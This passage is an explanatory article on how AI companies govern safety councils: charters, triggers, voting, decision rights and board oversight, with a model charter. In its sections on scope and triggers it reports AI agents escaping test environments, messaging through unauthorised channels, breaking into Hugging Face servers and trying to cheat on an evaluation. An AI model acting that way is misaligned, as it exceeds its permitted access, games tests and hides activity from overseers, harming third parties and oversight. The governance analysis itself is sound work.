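# Governance of AI safety councils: charters, board oversight and the role of regulators

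## What an AI safety council is and why companies set them up

An AI safety council is a standing body of managers or experts inside an AI company that reviews the risks of the company's models. It decides, or advises on, whether the company may train a model further, let its own staff use it, or release it to customers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its council the Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work. Other companies name no such body in their published rules and leave these decisions to one or two executives.

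The job of an AI safety council took its present shape in 2023, when AI companies began to publish rules for models with dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. Somebody has to apply those rules, and test scores seldom show clearly whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, describes that decision as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. By setting up a council, a company chooses who makes that judgement.

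### Some basic terms

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, but exact definitions differ. The glossary of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines it as a model whose general abilities are close to or exceed those of other Google models. Legislators have preferred to define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows these legal thresholds, while its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own policy, does not depend on them.

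The *Preparedness Framework* is an example of a safety framework, a company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. OpenAI uses two thresholds: a capability is "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and "Critical" if it opens a new route without ready precedent. Models with High capability need adequate safeguards before release, and those with Critical capability also need them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release.

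That last rule matters because of internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Google singles out "high-risk" internal deployments, such as letting a model build the company's own security infrastructure or automate AI research. A council that meets only before public launches would never see these. If a model could help outsiders do harm, Google requires adequate deployment safeguards for external release only, but if a model could greatly speed up AI research, it also requires them for high-risk internal use. OpenAI tightened its own practice after July 2026, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools, and that a model must pass one safety review before it moves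 from research to internal use and another before public release.

OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, are both public benefit corporations. The law requires directors of such a company to balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of the people its activities affect, and its stated public mission. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) lists these three considerations for Anthropic. This duty does not specify how much profit directors should give up for a given gain in safety, or require them to have a safety council.

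### One release, five bodies

People easily confuse a safety council with four other bodies. An imagined case shows where each would act. A company has promised customers a new model and plans to release it on 1 March. In January, its testers find that the model can discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software.

The safety council reviews the case first. Its members read the test results and the engineers' account of the safeguards, and ask whether those safeguards are good enough for this release. They conclude that the filters stop most requests for help with an attack but miss too many, and they recommend that only vetted customers get access until the engineers fix the filters. The council's charter, the document that sets its purpose, members and powers, determines whether the chief executive may ignore this advice.

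A board safety committee consists of company directors. It receives the council's recommendation and the chief executive's decision, asks whether management followed its own rules, and intervenes if it has the power and is willing to use it. It runs no tests and would not normally study each filter. OpenAI's is the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business. The similarly named Safety Advisory Group works for management, which the committee oversees. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, which helps oversee the safety and security of its models, according to Sharma (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*.

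An outside advisory board, often called an ethics board, draws its members from outside the company, usually from universities, campaign groups or other firms. In the imagined case, the company might have consulted it the previous autumn on a broader question, such as whether to sell a model with such skills to police forces at all. Its members know only what the company chooses to show them, and the company can usually disregard their advice. A body's name does not show whether it is a safety council or an advisory board. In December 2025 OpenAI announced plans for a "Frontier Risk Council", which sounds like a safety council but was to be an advisory group that would bring experienced cyber defenders into close collaboration with OpenAI's teams (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*, Bloomberg).

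In April, internal auditors would pull the records and check whether the testers had run every test that the safety framework requires, whether the council had seen the bad results as well as the good ones, and whether the engineers had restricted access to vetted customers. They would not judge whether the model is too dangerous. Internal auditors work separately from the people who build models and those who manage risk, and they report to the board. Few AI companies include them in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies, gave seven of them a score of 0% for the involvement of internal audit. The score measures only what the frameworks contain, so a company may well have auditors who review its models without having publicly committed to it.

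Scientists at a government safety institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, might test a company's model with the company's agreement and pass their findings to the company and to ministers. The British institute cannot license or forbid a release. That requires a different kind of public body, a regulator with statutory powers.

### From ethics boards to safety frameworks

Technology companies sought advice on AI before they adopted rules. On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders who were to meet four times that year to discuss matters such as facial recognition. Google employees objected to one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements on transgender people and immigration. More than two thousand employees signed a petition for her removal, and another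 member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had held a meeting.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, got much further with the ethics board of outside experts it had set up in 2018. In 2019 it took the board's advice to keep face recognition off its cameras. In the spring of 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Then a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and days later Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones for use in schools. Axon paused the project after an outcry, but nine board members still resigned.

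The two bodies failed at different points. Google's council collapsed over its membership before anyone had consulted it. Axon's board had members the company respected, a record of influence and a clear vote on almost the same product, but it had no right to hold the company back once the chief executive changed his mind. The board's 2019 success on face recognition had depended on his agreement.

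Microsoft had meanwhile put its reviewers inside the company. In 2017 it set up Aether, a committee of researchers, engineers and lawyers that advised its leaders on AI. In 2019 it added an Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide rules and reviews what Microsoft calls sensitive uses. Insiders can see unfinished products and private test results, which outsiders at Google and Axon could see only by invitation, but the company whose plans they review also pays their salaries.

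Safety frameworks gave these bodies their first fixed rule about when a model was too dangerous to release. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company policy of this kind followed that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve companies with such policies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, is the important one for the history of safety councils because it made a new Safety Advisory Group part of the framework. A council could now meet when a model might have reached a threshold, and judge whether the model's safeguards were good enough for the proposed use.

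### The bodies that exist now

The table shows what six companies had made public by late 2026. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) covers the forum that approves launches and a council that includes directors. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* covers the older review council, and Google DeepMind (2025) describes the council for AGI. The main source for Anthropic is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, together with the policy's change log on the company's website. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) are the sources for the two companies that name no council. xAI, the maker of Grok, is now part of SpaceX.

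| Company | Body | Level | Stated power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Management | Assesses risks and recommends; the chief executive or a delegate decides | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Board (OpenAI Foundation) | Oversees safety; can require changes and halt a release | Stokel-Walker |
| OpenAI | Frontier Risk Council (planned in December 2025) | Outside | Advises on cybersecurity | Coulton |
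| Anthropic | No council in its release procedure; chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Management | Decide on development and release | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* |
| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee | Board | Helps oversee model safety and security | Sharma |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Outside | Appoints and removes four of seven directors; can request outside review of risk reports and approves the reviewers | Stokel-Walker; Anthropic, change log |
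| Google DeepMind | Launch Review forum | Management | Approves model releases | Google, *AI Responsibility Update* |
| Google DeepMind | Responsibility and Safety Council | Management | Evaluates research and projects against Google's AI Principles; advises teams | Google DeepMind, *Responsibility & Safety* |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety Council | Management | Recommends safety measures for AGI | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
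| Google | AGI Futures Council | Senior managers and Alphabet directors | Complements the launch reviews | Google, *AI Responsibility Update* |
| Meta | No council named; Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Management | Set the risk level; approve a release or ask for more tests or safeguards | Meta |
| Microsoft | Office of Responsible AI | Management | Writes company rules; reviews sensitive uses | Microsoft's own accounts of its AI programme |
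| xAI | No council, officer or board committee named | None stated | "Internal governance structures and practices" | xAI |

Google names the most governance bodies, but none of them appear in its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Where the framework calls for a decision, it refers to "the appropriate governance function", and its governance section is a single paragraph on clearly defined responsibilities and escalation. Readers have to combine two documents to infer that the Launch Review forum decides whether to release a model that has passed a danger threshold. The AGI Futures Council is also hard to classify as a board or management body, because its members include both directors and the managers whom a board is supposed to oversee.

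OpenAI's entries may change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* after its model Astra neared the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In November, OpenAI still named the advisory group and the board committee as the bodies that may review and oversee its decisions.

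Whether a company has a safety council is a poor measure of how well it manages safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which outside reviewers compare AI companies, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked it first in five of six domains, including governance, even though Anthropic's release procedure relies on two named officers and no council. xAI, which has no council and names no responsible officer, fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade. But the index covers far more than governance, so the low grade cannot be attributed to the missing council. A named officer whom staff, directors and reporters can hold responsible for a decision may well be more useful than a committee with a vague task.

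### Why a company would set up a body to stop it

Companies set up safety councils partly for practical reasons. A decision about a dangerous capability requires biologists, security engineers and lawyers to work together, with access to results that the company will not publish. New laws also push companies to write down how they assess and accept risk. Finally, companies want outsiders to believe them. OpenAI, for example, presents its internal governance as a way for the public, governments and competitors to trust that it follows its own policy.

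Managers who expect to be tempted later to put commercial goals ahead of safety can also use a council to try to constrain themselves now. Anthropic writes that its published safety goals should create pressure to do work that can run "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Safety councils have to work under the same conflict. Sharma imagines a company that has promised delivery and reserved computing capacity. Its safety team wants more tests, its sales team wants the release, and its finance chief expects a shortfall for the quarter.

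A company that sets up a safety council asks a body it created to stop it from doing what it wants to do. By default, the executives who want a launch also choose the council's members, fund its work and can rewrite its rules. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI has already given in to this kind of pressure to launch. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state sued the company in November 2026 over what Bonta calls an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has yet tested the claim. OpenAI points out that it has paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

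Although such pauses prove that a company can stop, they do not prove that its council can force it to, because a chief executive worried about lawsuits or bad press may reach the same decision alone. A council that has never opposed a launch may have had no reason to, or it may have learned that opposition is useless, and outsiders who see only the launches cannot tell which. The underlying difficulty is that these companies do not have to publish much about how they govern themselves, as Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker in an interview about OpenAI. Outsiders can examine the arrangements around the council, beginning with what its charter lets it do when the chief executive disagrees.

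## What a charter has to settle

A charter lets a company settle, before a launch, which models its safety council can review, who can vote, and which test results members should see. Without one, a council and a chief executive who disagree about a launch may also disagree about these questions.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sorts the design choices into five questions: what responsibilities the board has, what its legal structure is, who sits on it, how it makes decisions, and what resources it gets. The paper uses "ethics board" for any collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, so its examples include Axon's outside experts, Microsoft's Aether, and Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay on Facebook and Instagram. It draws on a handful of cases and does not measure which designs reduce harm. It also cautions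 that no single design suits every company.

### Purpose and legal structure

Schuett and colleagues list six jobs a board could do: advise the directors, oversee releases, support risk assessments, review how the company manages risk, interpret its ethical principles, and act as a contact for whistleblowers. If a charter has no purpose clause, managers can give the council whichever job is least inconvenient to them.

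The clause should also state what the council leaves to others. The people who build a model need to remain responsible for assessing it, because teams that expect a board to catch their mistakes may assess risks less thoroughly, as Schuett and colleagues point out. The council should also leave revenue to the chief executive, who already weighs it. If the council considered it too, the commercial case would be counted twice.

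The company must also decide whether the council is part of the firm or a separate legal entity. A contract can make an external council's decisions binding, although a company that ignores them faces at worst a claim for breach of contract. An internal council has access to more information, but senior managers can disband it, and its decisions are very hard to make legally binding. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept an external council with real power. The councils at OpenAI and Google DeepMind are internal, so their rules work only as long as managers and directors choose to follow them.

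### Scope: the Hugging Face incident

A scope clause lists the models and the stages of development and use that the council may review. Release is the obvious stage to include, and the Safety Advisory Group's advice in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* concerns that stage. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows how much a charter limited to release would miss.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, using closed environments and weaker safeguards than in the versions customers use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents got out of these environments, communicated with one another without permission, and broke into OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face. They were largely trying to cheat on the test. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and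 downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the harm occurred before anyone outside the company could use the model. A council with authority only over releases would have had no launch to review.

OpenAI's framework covered some internal use of models as well as their release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, interprets it as probably requiring safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal deployment once a model has High cyber capability. But a test may not count as deployment. People who run an evaluation are trying to find out whether a model is dangerous, and they may sincerely believe that the rules for dangerous models apply only after the evaluation.

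Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also leaves open whether the company's regular risk reports would cover a research model under test. The reports cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The company commits to including any model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

A safer scope clause explicitly names training and testing and includes models the company will never sell. OpenAI has since acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

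### Triggers for review

Even a council with a wide scope has to be convened. If its charter doesn't list the events that require a review, managers decide when to convene it, and their deadlines give them a reason not to.

OpenAI's staff had several warnings before July. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel and other instances of agents reaching the internet when they should not have. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing. The leaders of that response did not know about the message channel or understand its significance. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that this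 account of the early warnings comes from OpenAI. The company asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to the same article.

If the charter had required a review whenever a model under test reached the internet without permission, the matter would have gone to the council in May, six weeks before the break-in. Nobody can know whether its members would have stopped the tests, but they could have considered it. OpenAI now thinks some of the early signals should have led to a faster response.

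A different weakness of triggers based on test scores is that the results can be inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) reports that some of its models clearly approached a danger threshold, but its tests could not show whether they had passed it. In biology, the models pass most of the quick tests, which undermines a claim that the risk is low but does not prove that it is high. If a charter requires a review only when a model crosses a threshold, the testers can argue for weeks about whether the council should meet. It is better to require a review as soon as the testers cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold.

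### Members, quorum and votes

Google's 2019 council failed because of the choice of its first members. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a formation committee with enough time and expertise choose the first members, as one did for Meta's Oversight Board. They would then let the board appoint later members itself, since a company that keeps filling the seats can gradually change the board's direction. They would allow a member to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never for a substantive decision. Without such a rule, a manager can replace a member over an unwelcome vote.

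Members also need enough time for the work. Axon's ethics board had two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between. That may be enough to advise on a general policy, but nobody can properly examine a frontier model's safeguards at that pace.

The same votes can produce different results under different voting rules. On a council of ten, a majority of all members is six votes, but if the charter counts only the members present and seven attend, four are enough. A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part for a vote to be valid. Without one, a meeting of three members could clear a model by two votes to one.

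A quorum can also be too high. Schuett and colleagues warn that this may bias a board towards inaction, but the effect of inaction on safety depends on what happens by default. If a launch goes ahead unless the council objects, managers benefit when too few members turn up to form a quorum. If it needs the council's consent, members can block it by staying away, without giving a reason. The charter therefore has to specify what happens when the council fails to decide, as well as whether its decisions are advice, consent or a veto.

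### Information, money and outside advisers

A council that sees only what managers send it can be misled, however carefully it deliberates. The company might withhold results, overemphasise the good ones, send them late or bury the important ones in a long document, and Schuett and colleagues note that it may do some of this unintentionally. They advise boards to combine several sources and cross-check them. To do this, an internal council needs the right to request documents and question staff directly.

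A charter has to settle how much funding the board gets and who provides it. Budgets for ethics boards range from almost nothing to tens of millions of dollars, and Meta's Oversight Board has $20 million a year. A company that pays its board directly can use the money as leverage. Meta instead funds a trust several years in advance, and the trust pays for the board.

US law already guarantees some of these powers to audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a listed company's accounts and outside auditor. Congress called for the rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, then directed exchanges not to list companies that do not comply, as the SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* explains.

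Under SEC Rule 10A-3, set out in eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, the audit committee appoints the auditor, sets its pay, oversees its work, and resolves its disagreements with management over financial reporting. The committee must set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting, including a confidential and anonymous route for employees. It may hire its own lawyers and other advisers whenever it considers them necessary. The company must provide appropriate funding, "as determined by the audit committee", for the auditor, the advisers and the committee's ordinary expenses. This keeps a finance chief from undermining the committee's right to hire a lawyer by refusing to pay the bill. The Nasdaq exchange has added detailed requirements for the committee's charter, according to Securities Law Blog's *Drill Down On NASDAQ Audit Committee Requirements* (2019).

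The audit committee is a useful template, but a safety council cannot copy all of it. Audit committee members must be directors, and they may not accept consulting or other fees from the company beyond their pay for board work. Employees do not meet that test, so the independence rule suits a board safety committee better than an internal council. An internal council can still have an audit committee's powers over complaints, advisers and funding. However, Rule 10A-3 does not give the audit committee power to stop a product, and its auditor can check the accounts against established standards, which testers of dangerous AI capabilities mostly lack. A company that underfunds its audit committee also risks its stock market listing, although it first gets a chance to fix the problem, while a company that underfunds its safety council may be violating only its own policy.

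Anthropic has voluntarily adopted something close to the complaints procedure. Its staff can report suspected breaches of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* anonymously, with a choice of recipients. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. Anthropic also promises to update its board on these reports every quarter.

AI safety councils have to consider the cost of waiting, which audit committees seldom do. Sharma proposes that before a company approves a launch, its finance chief should work out how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, customer obligations, cash and pay. The 90-day figure is only a stress test. If such a delay would cause a financial crisis, the council has little real power to delay a launch, however generous its own budget.

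### Records, emergencies and publication

Without minutes, a chief executive who has overruled the council can later describe its advice as mixed. Sharma would require a record, made before the release, of who overrode the council and why. The minutes should also include dissenting votes.

The Hugging Face incident suggests that a shared register of warnings, open to whoever is on call, could also be useful. One OpenAI team had seen the agents' message channel in May, but the people who handled the July outage did not know about it. A register might have helped them connect the two.

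An emergency clause covers the hours before the council can meet. Meta's Oversight Board must normally give eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting and two days' notice of a remote one, except in an imminent emergency. OpenAI's agents regained access to the internet on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. Even two days' notice would have taken most of that time, so someone on duty needs the power to halt a run immediately.

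OpenAI has since introduced such a rule for its most severe alerts. Responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. A full council can deliberate better over the restart than over the stop, because by then the danger has passed and members have time to read the evidence.

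Publication matters most when a council has no binding power. If members can publish their advice, the company has to consider how the public, its staff and its shareholders would react if it ignored the advice. Without a publication clause, a member who disagrees can do little except stay silent, resign or leak. But a full account of a dangerous capability could help an attacker, and companies have trade secrets and personal data to protect. The charter should therefore specify who decides what to leave out. For some risk reports on its most capable models, Anthropic commits to letting an outside reviewer see the nearly complete text and comment publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable.

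### Amendment: how Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Whoever can amend a charter can remove any other clause in it. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a safety framework, not a council's charter, but its history shows the risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, in which the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fall behind.

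Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge. Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety. It will then delay until its own precautions match theirs. "Highly capable" means roughly that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic itself judges whether either situation has arisen, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell.

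Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose consent is not required. If the company wants to go ahead largely because competitors pose similar risks anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. But the board could remove that requirement after only consulting the trust.

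Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company pauses while less careful rivals continue, the rivals set the pace and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that the thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected, that governments have moved slowly, and that a single company may be unable to meet the highest requirements. Its example is security against the most capable state attackers, a standard that the research organisation RAND considers currently impossible to reach. Anthropic could have defined the later safety levels so that compliance was easy, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a statement in which the company also cited "heightened competition".

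Critics reply that a promise is of little use if the company withdraws it when keeping it becomes burdensome. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it has broken its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless. He asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

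Anthropic's argument about rivals is serious, and a unilateral pause might do little good. But competition was predictable in 2023, and the company acknowledges that when it removed the pledge, it did not yet face the situation it fears, in which a pause leaves less careful rivals ahead. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it allowed for releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a comparable one.

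A charter should be possible to amend, because companies also need to correct rules that are too weak. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes OpenAI doing this in August 2026. Anthropic issued three further versions of its policy between April and May 2026. A sensible compromise is to make a charter easy to strengthen and hard to weaken, and to decide in advance who judges whether a change would strengthen or weaken it. Readers also need to see what has changed. Anthropic's website offers marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.3 but not for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite.

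### A model charter

The following charter is for an imagined company, Larkfield AI, which trains frontier models and has a board safety committee. Its founders have accepted slower launches in return for a council that is hard to bypass. Another company might reasonably choose different numbers.

1. Purpose. The council judges whether the risk of severe harm from a model is low enough for the company to take the next step. It does not weigh revenue or launch dates. The teams that build a model remain responsible for assessing its risks.

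2. Scope. The council may review any model during training, testing, internal use and release, including models that Larkfield never intends to sell.

3. Triggers. The council meets before any training run larger than the company's previous ones, any test with reduced safeguards, the first internal use of a model, and any release. It also meets within 24 hours if testers cannot rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold, if a model leaves its permitted environment, or if two members ask.

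4. Members. The council has five employees from outside sales and product teams and four outside experts. The board safety committee appoints them for three years. It may remove a member only by a two-thirds vote and only for misconduct or long absence, never for a vote on a model.

5. Quorum and voting. Six members, including two outside experts, form a quorum. A step listed in article 3 needs five votes in favour, however many members attend. If the council does not decide, the step waits. Only the board safety committee may override the council, and it must give written reasons before the step begins.

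6. Information. Members may read any test result or log and question any employee. Managers deliver the full results, good and bad, five working days before a planned meeting. Employees may write to the council anonymously.

7. Money and advisers. The council decides what funding it needs for its work, and Larkfield pays. The council may hire its own lawyers and testers. Before each launch, the finance chief shows the board what a 90-day delay would cost.

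8. Records. The secretary records votes, reasons and dissents within three days and keeps a register of safety warnings that on-call staff can read.

9. Emergencies. The engineer on duty halts a run if nobody can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The run restarts only with the council's consent.

10. Publication. Twice a year Larkfield publishes the number of reviews, refusals and overrides, with reasons. The outside experts decide what to withhold, and they may withhold only personal data, trade secrets, details that would help an attacker, and information that the law protects.

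11. Amendment. The board may strengthen this charter by a simple majority. To weaken it, the board needs a two-thirds majority and the consent of three of the four outside experts, who also decide whether a change weakens the charter. Larkfield publishes the marked-up text and its reasons 60 days before a weakening takes effect, and no weakening applies to a model already under review.

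## Decision rights: who advises, who decides and who can stop a model

Under article 5 of the Larkfield charter, a launch needs five votes in favour and is put on hold if the council does not decide. The power to grant or refuse those votes is a decision right, which means a defined power over a particular decision. The hold is a default, which means the outcome when nobody uses that power. A charter can grant several kinds of decision right, each with its own default.

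| Right | What the holder can do | What happens if the holder does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommend a course to somebody else, who decides | The decision-maker does as he or she likes |
| Consent | Approve a proposed step, which cannot start without approval | The step waits |
| Veto | Forbid a proposed step before it starts | The step goes ahead |
| Halt | Stop something under way, such as a training run or a released model | It continues |
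| Restart | Allow a stopped activity to resume | It stays stopped |
| Override | Proceed against a council's advice, veto or halt | The council's objection stands |

People often say "veto" when they mean a right of consent, but the two have different effects when a council is slow, divided or absent. The launch goes ahead if the council has only a veto, but must wait if it needs the council's consent. A council that doubts it will hear about every launch in time should therefore ask for a right of consent.

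Under Larkfield's charter, the engineer on duty decides whether to halt a model, and the council decides whether to restart it. A mistaken halt usually wastes some computing time, but a mistaken restart may repeat the accident.

The value of a veto depends on who can override it. If the chief executive has that power, the council can demand an explanation but cannot prevent the launch. If only the board has it, the chief executive has to persuade the directors before the launch can go ahead.

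### How OpenAI decides

An appendix to OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* describes the company's decision procedure, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to the same appendix. Suppose OpenAI had built the model imagined earlier, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, and wanted to release it on 1 March.

Testers first run automated tests. OpenAI has decided in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a danger threshold. The testers put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which could involve human experts attacking the model or outside evaluators assessing it.

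If the model has High capability, staff also prepare a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The group may then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other conditions, such as limiting access to vetted customers. The group tries to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so disagreements don't have to go to a vote.

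The group's recommendation goes to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, who makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept the remaining risk. Under the framework, OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group's participation, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". However, the group has the final say on whether the framework covers a model in ambiguous cases, and it approves the company's descriptions of how a model could lead to severe harm.

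The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board may reverse it or order a different course. Stokel-Walker reports that, under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can also halt a release that meets the company's safety thresholds. But the published procedure does not require the committee's consent before a launch, so the committee would have to learn of the problem before 1 March or act when customers already have the model.

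It is not entirely clear from OpenAI's November 2026 account how often the advisory group takes part in the safety reviews between stages. OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. Under the 2025 framework, the group's duties include reviewing every covered deployment.

OpenAI's written defaults are more cautious than its decision rights. The company does not release a model with an unacceptable level of remaining risk unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. If a model has Critical capability, the 2025 framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

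The Critical default became relevant in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model the company had placed at that level, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws. *Path to Astra* also discussed the stronger safeguards the model would need. OpenAI already planned to offer Astra "soon" to a limited group, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. The safeguards may well be good, but the default lasts only until the company has written a standard, so its strictness depends on the company's own judgement of that standard.

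### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic would handle the imagined model without a council. According to Sharma, the company's IPO filing describes how its Frontier Red Team, a group of internal testers, analyses before each release whether a model could help cyberattackers. Anthropic then decides case by case whether to delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use.

Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models in risk reports, which set out why it believes the benefits justify the risks. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on the resulting plans for development or release, as Sharma explains. Each has a veto if both must agree, but the officer only advises if Amodei has the final say. Sharma urges investors to ask how Anthropic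 would resolve disagreements among management, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that appoints a majority of the directors.

Anthropic needs the consent of both the board and the trust when its case for proceeding depends largely on the argument that competitors already pose similar risks. This is a stronger check than any in OpenAI's ordinary release procedure, because Anthropic cannot proceed if either body does not respond.

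The requirement's weak point is its trigger. Sharma says it applies when the case relies "heavily" on other developers' risks, while GovAI, analysing version 3.0, says it applies when the decision rests "partly" on them. Many borderline cases would rest partly, but not heavily, on those risks. A chief executive who wanted to avoid a vote could present the safeguards as the main argument and the competitors as background. Sharma also asks who ensures that Anthropic obtains the required approvals before it proceeds.

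OpenAI's framework contains a similar exception. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are more specific than Anthropic's, but the framework does not require the board or an outside body to agree beforehand.

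A risk report can also serve as a warning. GovAI points out that Anthropic could use one to signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high, even while it proceeds with its own model. Such a warning may inform legislators, but it does not itself stop any model.

Some outsiders still cannot tell who makes the final decision. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Anthropic's policy does name two officers, but the company can change that policy more easily than its corporate charter.

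### Votes, vetoes and mistakes

A company that wants a stronger council might give every member a veto. Some arithmetic shows the benefits and drawbacks of doing so.

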